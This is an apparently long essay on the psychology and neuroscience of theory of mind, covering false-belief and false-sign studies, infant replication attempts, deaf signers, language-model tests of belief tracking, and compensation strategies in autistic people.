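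But the comparison with photographs again leaves it unclear whether the junction responds to Emily's belief because it is a state of mind or because it is wrong. Josef Perner, Markus Aichhorn and others separated the two possibilities by adding stories about false signs. In one, a sign to a monastery points to a path through the woods until some children turn it towards a golf course. The reader has to say where the monastery is according to the sign.

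The two sides of the brain gave different results. Arora, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, report that two studies found the same pattern:

| Region | Response to false signs |
|---|---|
| Left junction | As strong as to false beliefs, and stronger than to photographs |
| Right junction | Weaker than to false beliefs, and no different from photographs |

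The left junction thus behaves as the general view predicts, while the right junction distinguishes beliefs even from signs that are equally wrong.

### What the left and right junctions might do

Arora and colleagues think that the left side keeps track of differences in perspective. They define a perspective by separating what a representation is about from how it presents that thing. Emily and the reader are both thinking about John's car, but Emily represents it as a Porsche. The sign and the reader's own knowledge are likewise about the same monastery but put it in different places. The photograph doesn't conflict with what the reader knows, because it shows where the apple used to be.

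A meta-analysis by Schurz and colleagues supports this account. It compared 25 imaging studies of false beliefs with 14 studies in which people judged what a scene looks like from another position. The two sets of results overlapped in the left junction but not in the right. The method spreads each reported peak of activity over tissue up to 20 millimetres away, so an overlap doesn't prove that the same cells are active in both tasks. Another study tested the same participants on visual perspective and on judgments about people, and found no overlap. However, the judgments were about which of two objects a figure preferred, and participants could make them from the figure's gestures and expression without thinking about a false belief.

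Arora and colleagues also tested a case where nobody is mistaken. Participants read about a bus trip with a driver and a tour guide, then learned that "the tour guide is also the driver". Understanding this requires connecting two ways of thinking about one person. The sentence activated the left side more than a similar sentence about the tour guide having an apprentice, and the activity overlapped with the activity found in the meta-analysis. Both sentences are about people, so the difference is hard to attribute to reading about people.

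The function of the right junction is less certain. *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* (Schurz and Perner, 2015) compared nine theories with the results of imaging studies that used six types of task. The right junction was active both when people predicted an opponent's move in a game and when they judged from a photograph of someone's eyes whether the person was concerned. If it represented only thoughts and beliefs, it should have been active in only the first of these two tasks. Perner's own theory, which links perspective to areas slightly higher up, did best. All its predictions held, but he helped decide what each theory predicted, and some of these decisions were matters of judgment.

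Some researchers think the right junction's function is not specific to minds. In one theory, it makes predictions about outside events and corrects them when they fail. Others link the junctions on both sides of the brain to attention, particularly attention captured by something in the surroundings. These accounts can explain why so many different tasks activate the region. They explain the false-sign results less well, because a sign that points the wrong way should also violate a reader's expectations, yet the right junction responds to it no more than to a photograph.

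Stone and Gerrans point out that evidence from brain damage favours a more general system. In *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues gave 11 patients a non-verbal false-belief task and a closely matched photograph task. The patients' patterns of success and failure on the two tasks were strikingly similar. This doesn't rule out a part of the brain that handles only beliefs, since an injury can damage neighbouring areas together and 11 patients can't represent every kind of injury. But if adults had separate systems for beliefs and photographs, one would hope to find some patients who had lost only the one for beliefs.

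Spectrum (2013), a news site about autism research, reported a study in which autistic people and a comparison group showed no difference in brain activity while considering what others thought or believed. This counts against the simple idea that the belief regions fail to respond in autism. It doesn't show that both groups reason in the same way, because similar activity can produce different answers.

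### Whether a specialised region has to be innate

Even if the right temporoparietal junction responds only to thoughts about minds, Leslie would need a further argument to show that people are born with this specialisation, because the visual word form area becomes specialised for written words through learning.

Baron-Cohen acknowledges that a selective impairment wouldn't settle the matter either. Reading again provides a comparison. *Domain Specificity vs. Domain Generality* (Ventura and Cruz, 2023) reports that some people can't recognise faces but read normally, while some people with dyslexia read badly but recognise faces well. Some of these people have had a brain injury, and others have had the difficulty since childhood. Larger studies suggest that problems with faces and words often go together, so the separation may not be complete. Even so, a child can have particular trouble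 with reading, which everyone has to learn, so a child who had particular trouble with beliefs might also be struggling with something that other children learn.

The example of reading is also compatible with inborn structure. Ventura and Cruz describe a proposal that the brain creates a region for words by dividing up an older system for faces. The left side of the brain may suit reading because it was already better at detecting fine edges, and learning to read may push face recognition towards the right side. If theory of mind develops in a similar way, its location in adults would reflect both what the tissue was already good at and what the person learned, and a scan of an adult couldn't separate the two.

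### What each view can still claim

The results for false signs are hard for simulation theory to explain, because children can't put themselves in the place of a signpost. A simulation theorist could say that both tasks require children to set aside what they know about the real location. That would explain the correlation in ordinary versions, but not why autistic children fail both of Iao and Leekam's tasks, in which they never know the location.

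Nativists can answer that understanding a sign may also involve thinking about minds. People put up signs to inform others, so a child might understand a false sign by asking what someone who trusted it would believe. This would explain why performance on signs and beliefs correlates, why training on one can help with the other, and why autistic children fail both. It doesn't explain why the right junction responds to false signs as it does to photographs. Leslie's theory doesn't specify where in the brain the mechanism is, so a nativist could place it in the left junction instead. But the left junction also responds when a tour guide turns out to be the driver, which suggests that its function is much wider than representing beliefs.

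Nativists could also drop the claim that the inborn mechanism explains how children understand misrepresentation, but keep the claim that it draws children's attention to people's mental states. The mechanism would then be closer to the simpler inborn parts that Baron-Cohen proposes. The general view could accept an inborn bias in attention, as long as children work out what beliefs are through ordinary learning.

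Supporters of the general view still have to explain the right junction's response to beliefs. They can say that the region becomes specialised through years of dealing with people, or that beliefs differ from signs in what they cause. Emily will act on her belief about the car, whereas the sign to the monastery doesn't act at all. A fairer comparison might therefore use a machine that acts on wrong information, such as a delivery robot that drives to a customer's old address because nobody has updated its map. If the right junction responded as strongly to the robot as to Emily, that would suggest it handles anything that acts on a picture of the world. A nativist could reply that people were treating the robot as if it had a mind.

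## What infants start with and what language and teaching add

Infants have had far less time to learn about people than the adults in brain-imaging studies. If babies who can't yet talk expected people to act on false beliefs, that would favour an inborn mechanism such as Leslie's, because a general learner would have had only months of evidence and no conversation to help. Learning would be a more likely explanation if the ability came late and its timing depended on what children were told.

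### Testing children who can't answer questions

In 1994 Wendy Clements and Josef Perner told children about a mouse called Sam, whose home had two exits with a box in front of each. Sam thought his cheese was in one box, but it was now in the other. Most young three-year-olds *said* Sam would come out by the box that held the cheese, but *looked* at the exit by the box where he thought it was. Children under three showed no sign of looking there.

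Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, and Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used this to test 15-month-olds in 2005. In one condition, described by Powell, Hobbs and colleagues in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, a woman put a toy watermelon in one of two boxes. While closed doors hid her from view, the watermelon moved along a track into the other box. She then came back and reached into one of the boxes. Infants looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the watermelon, as if they had expected her to reach into the box where she had left it.

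Two years later, Victoria Southgate and others tested whether 25-month-olds would predict an action before it happened. In their film, a woman sat behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A bear puppet put a ball in a box, the windows lit up with a chime, and the woman reached through the window above the ball. In the test, which followed two such practice trials, the woman turned away when a telephone rang, and the puppet took the ball away so that its real location could not attract the infants' eyes. The windows lit up again and the film froze. Most of the 20 infants in the analysis looked first at the window above the box where the woman should have expected the ball to be.

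### Attempts to repeat the results

Other researchers used versions of this film with apes, deaf children and autistic adults, but many attempts to repeat the original result failed. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) made one of the closest attempts in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. Their team, which included two of the original authors, showed 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest the original film with a bell in place of the telephone.

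Kampis and colleagues had to exclude 70 children, mostly for looking away at important moments. Of the other 90, only 49 looked at the correct window in the second practice trial, when the woman knew where the ball was, compared with about 45 expected from guessing. Of these 49 children, 22 looked at the correct window in the false-belief test, also no better than guessing. Since the children did not reliably predict the woman's action even when she had a true belief, their failure can't show that they don't understand false beliefs. Kampis and colleagues conclude that the film cannot test this understanding in two-year-olds, so the original result no longer counts as evidence for it.

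Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues also failed to find the effect in 78 25-month-old children, though they found it in 115 adults (*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, 2018). When Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies of this and similar methods, failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes.

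Powell and colleagues had mixed results with other methods. They adapted Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment for 18-month-olds, and in two large samples the infants showed no clear expectation about where a woman would reach. They had changed some details of the procedure, so the original version might still work. They had more success with a helping task, in which a woman put a toy tiger in a box and left. Someone else then moved it to a second box and locked both boxes. The woman returned and tugged at the first box. When she needed help, 59 of 94 infants went to the second box, where the tiger was.

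The helping result has a simpler explanation than an understanding of false belief. An infant might realise only that the woman didn't know where the tiger was, and guess that she wanted it. Powell and colleagues suggest that infants of this age may keep track of who knows what without representing what a mistaken person believes.

### ManyBabies 2

ManyBabies is a consortium of researchers who run the same infant experiment in many laboratories. Its second project, ManyBabies 2, brought together researchers who had reported early understanding of belief and others who had failed to find it. They began with the simpler question of whether viewers expect a character who knows where something is to act differently from one who doesn't. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) presents the results, and *Implicit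 Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the full manuscript.

The team analysed data from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. They watched a cartoon in which a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of the two lower exits and hides in the box beside it. The bear then follows through the tunnel, and the researchers recorded which exit each viewer looked at while the bear was out of sight. In the four practice trials, toddlers and adults reliably looked at the exit by the mouse, so this cartoon solved the problem that had undermined the earlier film.

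In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. In one version, a bear watched the mouse change boxes. In the other, the bear left after seeing the mouse enter the tunnel and came back when the mouse was already in the second box. In both versions, the bear then went into the tunnel and the picture froze for four seconds. Viewers who keep track of what the bear knows should look at the mouse's exit more when the bear has seen the move. The table shows the percentages implied by the team's statistical models for the first test trial.

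| Viewers | Bear | First looks at the mouse's exit | Looking time at the mouse's exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Knew | 62% | 58% |
| Adults | Did not know | 40% | 38% |
| Toddlers | Knew | 57% | 56% |
| Toddlers | Did not know | 69% | 66% |

The adults behaved as expected, and even looked more at the wrong exit when the bear was ignorant, as if they expected a bear that didn't know where the mouse was to choose wrongly. Contrary to the prediction, the toddlers looked at the mouse's exit for longer when the bear did not know where the mouse was than when it did. The evidence for this was strong for looking time but weak for first looks. The older toddlers did no better than the younger ones.

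Nobody knows why, but the toddlers may have been unable to follow both animals. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults switched their gaze between mouse and bear about 2.5 times on average and toddlers about 1.3 times, so many toddlers may not have noticed whether the bear was watching. The team also considers a much more generous explanation, that toddlers understood the bear was lost and looked towards the mouse because they expected it to signal to the bear. The data don't directly support this, but an experiment with less friendly animals could test it.

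ManyBabies 2 did not test false belief. The ignorant bear had not seen the mouse go into either box, so it had no reason to believe that the mouse was in the wrong one. The result also doesn't show that toddlers can't tell knowledge from ignorance, since O'Neill's two-year-olds did take account of what a parent had seen. The team warns against drawing firm conclusions from a negative result, because it designed the cartoon to allow a later comparison with false beliefs rather than to be as simple as possible. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues conclude from the consortium's first decade that testing more babies makes an average more precise but does not reveal whether a long look means surprise, interest or confusion.

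The study does weaken the argument that infants' behaviour points to an inborn mechanism. That argument needs a method that reliably shows infants tracking other people's beliefs. The study's method, designed by experts from both sides of the debate, did not reliably show toddlers tracking even what a character had seen.

### A memory that favours what others saw

Some recent work suggests that what other people see influences very young infants, though perhaps not because the infants think about beliefs. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of infants' pupils, which widen when something surprises them. The infants watched films in which an object moved from one hiding place to another while a woman either saw the move or missed it because a curtain was down. The object then reappeared, sometimes from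 the place it had left.

When the woman had not seen the object move, the 97 nine-month-olds reacted as if they expected it to be where she had last seen it. The 79 eighteen-month-olds seemed to remember where it really was. Tebbe and colleagues think that young babies remember events better when they witness them with someone else, which would help them learn from adults but sometimes leave them with an outdated memory.

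Such a baby could look where Sally thinks her chocolate is without representing her belief, simply because the baby also remembers the chocolate being there. However, infants who made this memory error were no better at predicting where the woman would reach, so the error may not explain successful predictions in other experiments.

Babies also seem to expect people to look for information. In an experiment described in a *Research Summary* from the Central European University, a character could climb either of two equally accessible platforms, one with a view into two boxes and the other with a view into only one box. Babies were surprised when he chose the less useful view. This suggests that babies understand early on that people look in order to find things out, which a child could understand without any idea that people can be wrong.

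### Predicting people without thinking about beliefs

Even if infants reliably passed false-belief tests, there would be more than one possible explanation. Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested in 2005 that infants might use behaviour rules, such as "people look for things where they last saw them". A child could learn this rule by watching people search, and use it to predict correctly where Sally will look without considering what she believes.

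Southgate's team had tried to exclude such shortcuts by using two versions of the test. In one, the woman saw the ball move from the left box to the right before she turned away, so she should reach to the right. In the other, she turned away before the move, so she should reach to the left. An infant who always looked at the ball's first location would fail the first version, and one who always looked at its last location would fail the second. But an infant who used the rule that people look for things where they last saw them would pass both.

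Cecilia Heyes proposed a different explanation, "submentalizing", in which general processes of attention and memory produce behaviour that looks like mind-reading. For example, an infant might be distracted when the woman turns away at the sound of the telephone, and fail to remember what happened to the ball next. The infant would then look at the window that matches the woman's belief, but for reasons that have nothing to do with her. *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* tested this kind of explanation and found no link between infants' distractibility and where they looked in a false-belief test. However, only 7 of the 22 infants looked first at the correct side, so there were few correct looks for distraction to explain.

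Heyes's idea has held up better in studies of adults. People count the dots in a pictured room more slowly when a figure in the room sees fewer dots than they do, and Low and colleagues cited this as part of their evidence that people automatically track what others see. But an arrow in place of the figure has the same effect, perhaps because both draw attention to one wall.

Conway, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task*, devised a way to distinguish the two explanations. They built a physical model of the room and gave participants two telescopes, one yellow and one green. Both had clear lenses, but participants learned by looking through them that the optics of one made the dots disappear while leaving the wall behind them visible. Participants then did the counting task on a computer, with one of the telescopes held to the figure's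 eye or placed at the tip of an arrow.

When the telescope blocks the figure's view of the dots, the figure never sees the same number as the participant. If people automatically work out what the figure sees, blocking its view should remove the usual advantage on trials where the two views would otherwise match. If the figure merely directs attention, blocking its view should make no difference. In data from 43 people, Conway and colleagues found no evidence that participants took account of what the figure could see.

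In the earlier study where the interference depended on whether the figure's goggles were transparent, participants also had to judge the figure's view on some trials, and could have kept doing so on the others out of habit. Conway and colleagues repeated the design with and without those trials and found no effect of the goggles either way. These experiments concern sight, not belief, and adults can certainly work out what others see when they try. But the results make it less likely that adults have an automatic system for doing so, and the apparent existence of that system in adults was one reason to think infants have one.

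### Learning to read minds

In a 2014 paper comparing mind reading with reading print, Heyes and Chris Frith accept that infants can form accurate expectations about behaviour. They argue that thinking explicitly about beliefs is a different ability, which adults pass on to children through conversation and instruction. A parent who says "She's looking in the basket because she thinks it's still there" names a state the child can't see and connects it with behaviour the child can see. On this account, evolution provides a general capacity for learning, together with small biases such as a tendency to attend to faces and voices.

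One objection is that teaching already requires some understanding of minds, since a pupil with no idea what a teacher was trying to convey could hardly learn from explanations. Heyes and Frith can answer that simpler abilities are enough to begin with. A child who follows a parent's gaze and expects people to pursue goals can learn many words before learning "think", much as children learn to speak before they learn to read.

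If the account is right, children should understand beliefs later where adults talk about them less. In Samoa, where people often consider it improper to speculate about others' thoughts, Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble found that most children did not pass false-belief tasks until about age eight. A delay of several years is hard to explain if conversation only triggers the concept of belief, as Scholl and Leslie could argue.

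### Deaf people with little access to language

Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom don't sign fluently. These children may see plenty of social life but miss most of the conversation about it. In 1995, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave a version of the Sally and Anne task to 26 deaf Australian children aged eight to thirteen. Only 35% passed, although all had normal intelligence. Hearing children usually pass at four or five.

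In 2007, Brenda Schick and others tested how well 176 deaf children aged about four to eight understood other people's minds. Those who had deaf parents and had signed from birth did as well as hearing children of the same age, so deafness itself doesn't cause delays. Deaf children of hearing parents were delayed whether they used sign or speech, even on tasks that required very little language. Children did better if they had larger vocabularies and if they understood sentences such as "She thought the cake was in the cupboard", which can be true even if the cake was somewhere else.

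Children with better language may also have other advantages, such as easier relationships at home, that could explain why they do better on theory-of-mind tasks. Training experiments with hearing children help to rule this out. Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg randomly assigned preschoolers who failed false-belief tasks to different kinds of training. Those who practised sentences about what somebody had said, with no false beliefs involved, improved on theory-of-mind tasks, while those who practised another kind of complex sentence did not.

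Adults provide a stronger test, because they have had decades to learn by watching. Nicaraguan Sign Language began in the late 1970s, when new schools in Managua brought deaf children together. The first pupils developed an early form of the language, and younger pupils expanded it. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared eight signers from the first group, who were in their twenties on average, with ten from the second, who were about ten years younger. Participants had to complete picture stories about characters with false beliefs. The older signers had few signs for mental states and did poorly, while the younger ones had more and did much better. Over the next two years, some of the older signers learned more of these signs, and their understanding of false belief improved.

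Some deaf Nicaraguans who have never joined a signing community communicate with their families through gestures they invented, called homesign. In 2017 Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola compared a small group of adult homesigners with first-generation signers and with hearing people who had little schooling. The homesigners did as well as both groups at working out what someone else could see, how a thing looked from another side, and what an out-of-date photograph would show. But they did worse on false-belief tasks, even when the tasks used as little language as possible.

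The homesigners' success with the photographs shows that they could follow a story and set aside what was now true. Their difficulty may not have been limited to minds, though, and a false signpost would have tested that better.

Nativists can say, as Westra does, that such adults have the concept of belief but don't expect a task to be about it. This fits the first-generation signers' improvement, since learning to talk about beliefs would also teach them to expect the topic. It fits the homesigners less well, because they still had trouble when the tasks barely used language. If a mechanism gives every child the concept of belief by the second year, but some adults still can't use the concept after a lifetime among other people, then the mechanism explains much less than Leslie wanted it to.

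The same results are a problem for the simplest version of the general view. If people learned about beliefs just by watching behaviour and inferring its hidden causes, as a mechanic might learn about an engine, homesigners should have had more than enough evidence. The view could still be right if language counts as part of the evidence, because people who explain their actions give a learner information about hidden causes that behaviour alone reveals only indirectly.

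### How much is in the words themselves

Researchers can use language models to test how much a system can learn about beliefs from text alone. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models whose weights are public, using 192 short passages based on 12 stories. In one story, John leaves a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket, either in front of John or while he is away. The passage ends with a phrase such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "box" and "basket".

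In 14 of the 41 models, these probabilities changed reliably depending on whether the character had seen the move. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people who had each completed one passage. The models averaged only 56.4%, and guessing would give 50%. Trott and colleagues also found that no model's probabilities could fully account for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers.

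Word statistics came closer to explaining a smaller effect. People were more likely to choose the outdated location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The models tended to do the same, and the size of the human effect was near the middle of the models' range. The likely reason is that people often use "thinks" when they doubt that the belief is true. A learner can pick up this association from the words that usually appear around "thinks", but it must also keep track of what John saw to work out what he believes.

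All the models in the main analysis were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because their makers reveal too little about how they trained them. Across the sample, accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. If that trend continued, a model ten times as large as the best one in the sample would roughly match the human score. But developers train these models on far more text than anyone meets in a lifetime, so a match would show that language contains the information, but not that children could extract it from the amount they hear.

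## People who work out other minds by deliberate reasoning

If general reasoning is enough to understand people, someone who struggles to read others intuitively should still be able to work out what they think. Some autistic people report doing this, including the two or so Byrnes mentioned in his comparison with a car engine.

Their reports are only anecdotes. Byrnes acknowledged that he might have misunderstood them, and people are often poor judges of how their own minds work. Non-autistic people may learn about others the same way without noticing.

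Autistic people also differ too much for two of them to represent the rest. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* quotes and disputes several statements by psychologists who used to claim that difficulty with theory of mind is universal in autism. *Spontaneous theory of mind in autism* (Onda, Ichwansyah and colleagues, 2024) reports that half of autistic children pass standard false-belief tasks by about age nine, compared with about age four for other children. Researchers have therefore asked whether autistic children who pass do so in the usual way.

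### Right answers without looking ahead

In 2009, Atsushi Senju and others tested 19 adults with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis that doctors then used for autistic people with fluent language and no intellectual disability. The comparison group was 17 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. All the autistic adults answered standard false-belief questions correctly. Both groups also watched Southgate's film of the woman, the puppet and the ball, but nobody told them to think about the woman.

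When the windows lit up, 13 of the 17 non-autistic adults looked first at the window where the woman should expect to find the ball, compared with 8 of the 19 autistic adults. That difference could be due to chance, but the groups differed more clearly in how long they looked at each window. Non-autistic adults looked longer at the correct window, while autistic adults split their time almost evenly between the two.

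Senju's team concluded that the autistic adults didn't automatically keep track of what others believe, and had learned to answer the questions by reasoning in words. If so, they are a clear case of people using deliberate reasoning to make up for a missing ability. Byrnes thinks they were more likely uninterested in the woman than unable to track her beliefs. Nobody had asked them to pay attention to her, and they may have been wondering how the experimenters built the set. He would expect them to look more at the wrong window if they had misjudged her belief, and he points out that they didn't.

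However, equal looking fits both explanations. The ball was no longer in either box, so a viewer with no idea what the woman believed would also have had little reason to prefer one window. Senju's team argued that the autistic adults didn't lack interest, because they looked ahead during the practice trials. But viewers could do this by following the ball, without caring what the woman thought.

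Wu, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?*, tried to settle the question with a longer test of 32 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults. They added trials in which the woman's belief was true and told participants to expect questions about the videos. The table shows the average preference for the window that matched her belief, on a scale where 1 means looking only at that window and 0 means looking equally at both.

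| Group | Woman's belief was true | Woman's belief was false |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic adults | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Autistic adults | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Only the last figure, 0.07, was too close to zero to count as a preference. The autistic adults spent about as much time watching the woman and the puppet as the other group did, so they weren't ignoring her, but they could have watched her without wondering what she believed.

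The autistic adults scored lower on both kinds of trial, and the gap was no larger when the belief was false, so these results don't show a particular difficulty with false beliefs. The overall difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. In another version, where the ball stayed in the second box, neither group reliably looked at the window that matched the woman's belief.

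The poor replication record of looking tasks weakens both explanations. Researchers failed to replicate Southgate's result when they showed the film to two-year-olds, and Onda and colleagues cite failed replications with non-autistic adults too. If most adults don't reliably look ahead based on someone's belief, autistic adults who don't do so may lack neither the ability nor the interest. Onda and colleagues did find differences between autistic and non-autistic adults on a new task, in which viewers pulled a lever when a hidden object reappeared. But the lever gave viewers a reason to watch the object without giving them one to think about the character looking for it.

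### A comparison with two genetic syndromes

Ellis, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children with Cornelia de Lange...*, gave a looking task and spoken false-belief tasks to 22 autistic children and 34 typical children. They also tested nine children with Cornelia de Lange syndrome and nine with fragile X syndrome, genetic conditions that often involve intellectual disability and some of the social characteristics of autism.

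All three clinical groups did much worse than typical children on the spoken tasks. On the looking task, only the autistic children did worse. Autistic children with larger vocabularies scored higher on the spoken tasks, but vocabulary had no detectable relationship with where they looked.

Ellis and colleagues suggest that spoken tasks can underestimate some children's grasp of other people's beliefs and overestimate others'. A child with one of the syndromes may follow the character's belief but fail because the task also requires memory, self-control or talking to a stranger. An autistic child may reach the right answer through language, without following the belief in the usual way. This would support the idea that reasoning about beliefs in words is at least partly separate from anticipating what people will do.

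The evidence is thin, however. With only nine children in each syndrome group, a few children could change the result, and neither group did reliably better than chance on the looking task. The typical children looked at the correct window when the character's belief was false, but not reliably when it was true. This pattern is hard to explain if they were following beliefs, because the true-belief trials should have been easier.

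### Good social behaviour despite low scores

Where someone looks during a short film is also a poor guide to how they get on with people. Some autistic people do poorly on theory-of-mind tests but have few visible social difficulties. Psychologists call this compensation when a person achieves good social behaviour through another cognitive process while the usual one remains weak.

Livingston, Colvert and colleagues (2018), in *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind*, looked for compensation in 136 adolescents aged 10 to 15, of whom 101 met the criteria for autism and 35 had milder autistic characteristics. The researchers measured theory of mind by asking the adolescents to describe animations in which one triangle tries to influence what another thinks or feels. Trained observers rated the adolescents' social behaviour in a one-to-one assessment.

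The researchers then divided the adolescents into four groups. They also measured executive function (abilities such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between rules) and asked about anxiety.

| Theory-of-mind score | Social behaviour | Number | Average IQ | Executive function (out of 100) | Self-reported anxiety (out of 108) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | More difficulties | 40 | 85.5 | 74.8 | 23.3 |
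| Low | Fewer difficulties | 42 | 94.6 | 83.5 | 31.3 |
| High | Fewer difficulties | 34 | 101.9 | 82.2 | 26.7 |
| High | More difficulties | 20 | 97.1 | 80.8 | 23.2 |

Among the adolescents with low theory-of-mind scores, those with fewer social difficulties had higher IQs and better executive function. The difference in executive function remained after the researchers accounted for verbal IQ. Among those with high theory-of-mind scores, these differences were smaller and could easily be due to chance. This pattern would be expected if general abilities matter most to people who can't rely on the usual way of understanding other minds. Parents also reported fewer social difficulties in the second group than in the first, so its good behaviour wasn't limited to sessions with a trained observer in a quiet room.

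The study by Livingston and colleagues gives little reason to think that verbal reasoning matters more than other kinds. They emphasise verbal IQ because the difference in non-verbal IQ was not statistically significant, but the two differences were almost the same size, at 8.6 points for verbal IQ and 8.3 for non-verbal.

The second group also reported more anxiety than the first. The difference in total anxiety narrowly missed significance, but the differences in social phobia, panic and general worry were clearer. Parents' reports didn't show the same gap, so parents may have missed some of the anxiety. Compensation could be stressful, or anxious adolescents might try harder to fit in.

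One weakness of the grouping is that a theory-of-mind score counted as "low" if it was no higher than the median for typical adolescents, so about half of typical adolescents would also count as low. Among the low scorers, those with fewer social difficulties scored slightly higher on theory of mind than the rest, 2.7 against 2.2 out of 8. This difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it might explain some of their better behaviour.

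The study can't show that higher IQ or executive function caused the better behaviour. An adolescent who gets on well with others may have more chances to develop the skills these tests measure. The study also can't show how well the second group understood other people, since a person can behave appropriately without knowing what anyone is thinking.

### Shallow and deep compensation

Livingston and Happé (2017), in *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders*, distinguish between shallow and deep compensation. They compare shallow compensation to a blind person's white stick, which helps them avoid obstacles without giving them a picture of the room, and deep compensation to echolocation, which uses sound to build a detailed sense of the space that other people get through vision.

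Some adults with dyslexia read well by relying on context or the look of words, although they still have trouble processing speech sounds. Their difficulties return under time pressure or in a noisy room. Livingston and Happé expect shallow social compensation to break down in similar conditions, and deep compensation to be more flexible but perhaps slow.

For *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism*, Livingston, Shah and Happé (2019) collected written accounts from 136 adults of the strategies they use. Of these adults, 58 had an autism diagnosis, 19 considered themselves autistic without a diagnosis, and 59 had no diagnosis and did not consider themselves autistic but reported social difficulties. In *Quantifying compensatory strategies in adults with and without diagnosed autism*, Livingston, Shah and colleagues (2020) counted the strategies in most of these accounts.

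Shallow strategies included:

- laughing when other signs suggested that someone had made a joke
- following a prepared script in conversation
- making eye contact for an appropriate length of time
- rephrasing what someone had just said, to come across as a good listener

Deep strategies, unlike these, require knowing what the other person is thinking. Some participants combined gestures, facial expressions and context to infer a person's state of mind, and one woman described "systematically storing little patterns in each person and the context" to use later. Her approach is close to what Byrnes means by building a generative model, since she used past observations to infer hidden causes in new cases.

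Other deep strategies look more like mental simulation. Participants sometimes worked out what a person was thinking by assuming that the person shared their values and interests, or those of a character from television or a book. So deliberate reasoning about people can include using one's own mind as a model.

Of the 136 participants, 128 rated their strategies as somewhat or extremely successful. But participants said the strategies were often too slow for fast conversation and didn't work when it took an unexpected turn. Groups, noise and bright lights made them harder to use. One man thought he could make "all the right choices" if he had time to reflect. Another compared his strategies to a foreign language that he had learned well but that was "never native".

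Using these strategies could also be tiring. Of the 57 diagnosed adults who answered the question, 32 found them tiring and 15 energising. Many participants linked compensation to anxiety, depression or suicidal thoughts, especially when their efforts failed. When the strategies worked, doctors, employers and colleagues sometimes didn't believe that a person who seemed so ordinary needed help. Others said that compensation had helped them find work and friends, and that deep strategies could become "second nature" with practice.

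Deliberate reasoning may have few disadvantages when there is time to think. Wu and colleagues also gave their participants written stories about complicated social situations. Autistic adults scored an average of 13.3 out of 16, and non-autistic adults scored 13.6. The autistic adults spent about 29 seconds on a story before starting to answer, compared with 27 seconds for the non-autistic adults, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the autistic adults were reasoning their way to the answers, they did it almost as quickly and accurately as people who presumably relied more on intuition.

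The accounts of strategies come from volunteers, mostly women, who answered an advertisement about such strategies. They can't represent autistic people who have no such strategies, don't want any, or would find it hard to describe them in writing. But they show that Byrnes's acquaintances were not unusual in learning about people by deliberately looking for patterns.

### Whether theory of mind follows general intelligence

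If compensation relies on general reasoning, we might expect people who compensate more deeply to have higher general intelligence. In the 2020 analysis, participants with more education described more strategies overall, but the correlation between education and the number of *deep* strategies was only 0.02. But education is a rough proxy for intelligence, and the number of strategies a person mentions is a poor measure of how well any of them works.

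In 2018, Thomas Coyle and others looked for a link in the wider population by comparing students' scores on the ACT, an American college entrance test, with their results on two theory-of-mind tests. They concluded that differences in theory of mind were due to little more than general intelligence.

Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021), in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, analysed a larger version of the same data, with 278 students. One theory-of-mind test asked students to choose words for the expressions in photographs of eyes, and the other used stories about social blunders. They estimated general ability from what the ACT scores had in common, and theory of mind from what the two theory-of-mind tests had in common. The two estimates correlated at 0.57.

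The link is weaker in the students' actual scores than that figure suggests. The separate ACT scores correlated at only 0.20 to 0.33 with the theory-of-mind tests. Together, the ACT scores explained about 11% of the variation in theory-of-mind scores.

English and reading accounted for most of the link, and Navarro and colleagues could leave out mathematics without weakening it. They therefore think the link depends heavily on language, which both theory-of-mind tests require. But students who did well in mathematics also tended to do well in English (a correlation of 0.68), so mathematics might add little to the prediction even if general ability were important.

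Rajkumar, Yovan and colleagues (2008), in *Can only intelligent children do mind reading*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked 95 children in southern India, aged 8 to 11, to put sets of pictures in order. Some sets showed mechanical events, some showed familiar social routines, and some made sense only if a character had a false belief. To get a theory-of-mind score, the researchers took each child's score on the false-belief sets and subtracted the average of their scores on the other two kinds. This score had no reliable link with IQ, so they concluded that theory of mind is an independent ability.

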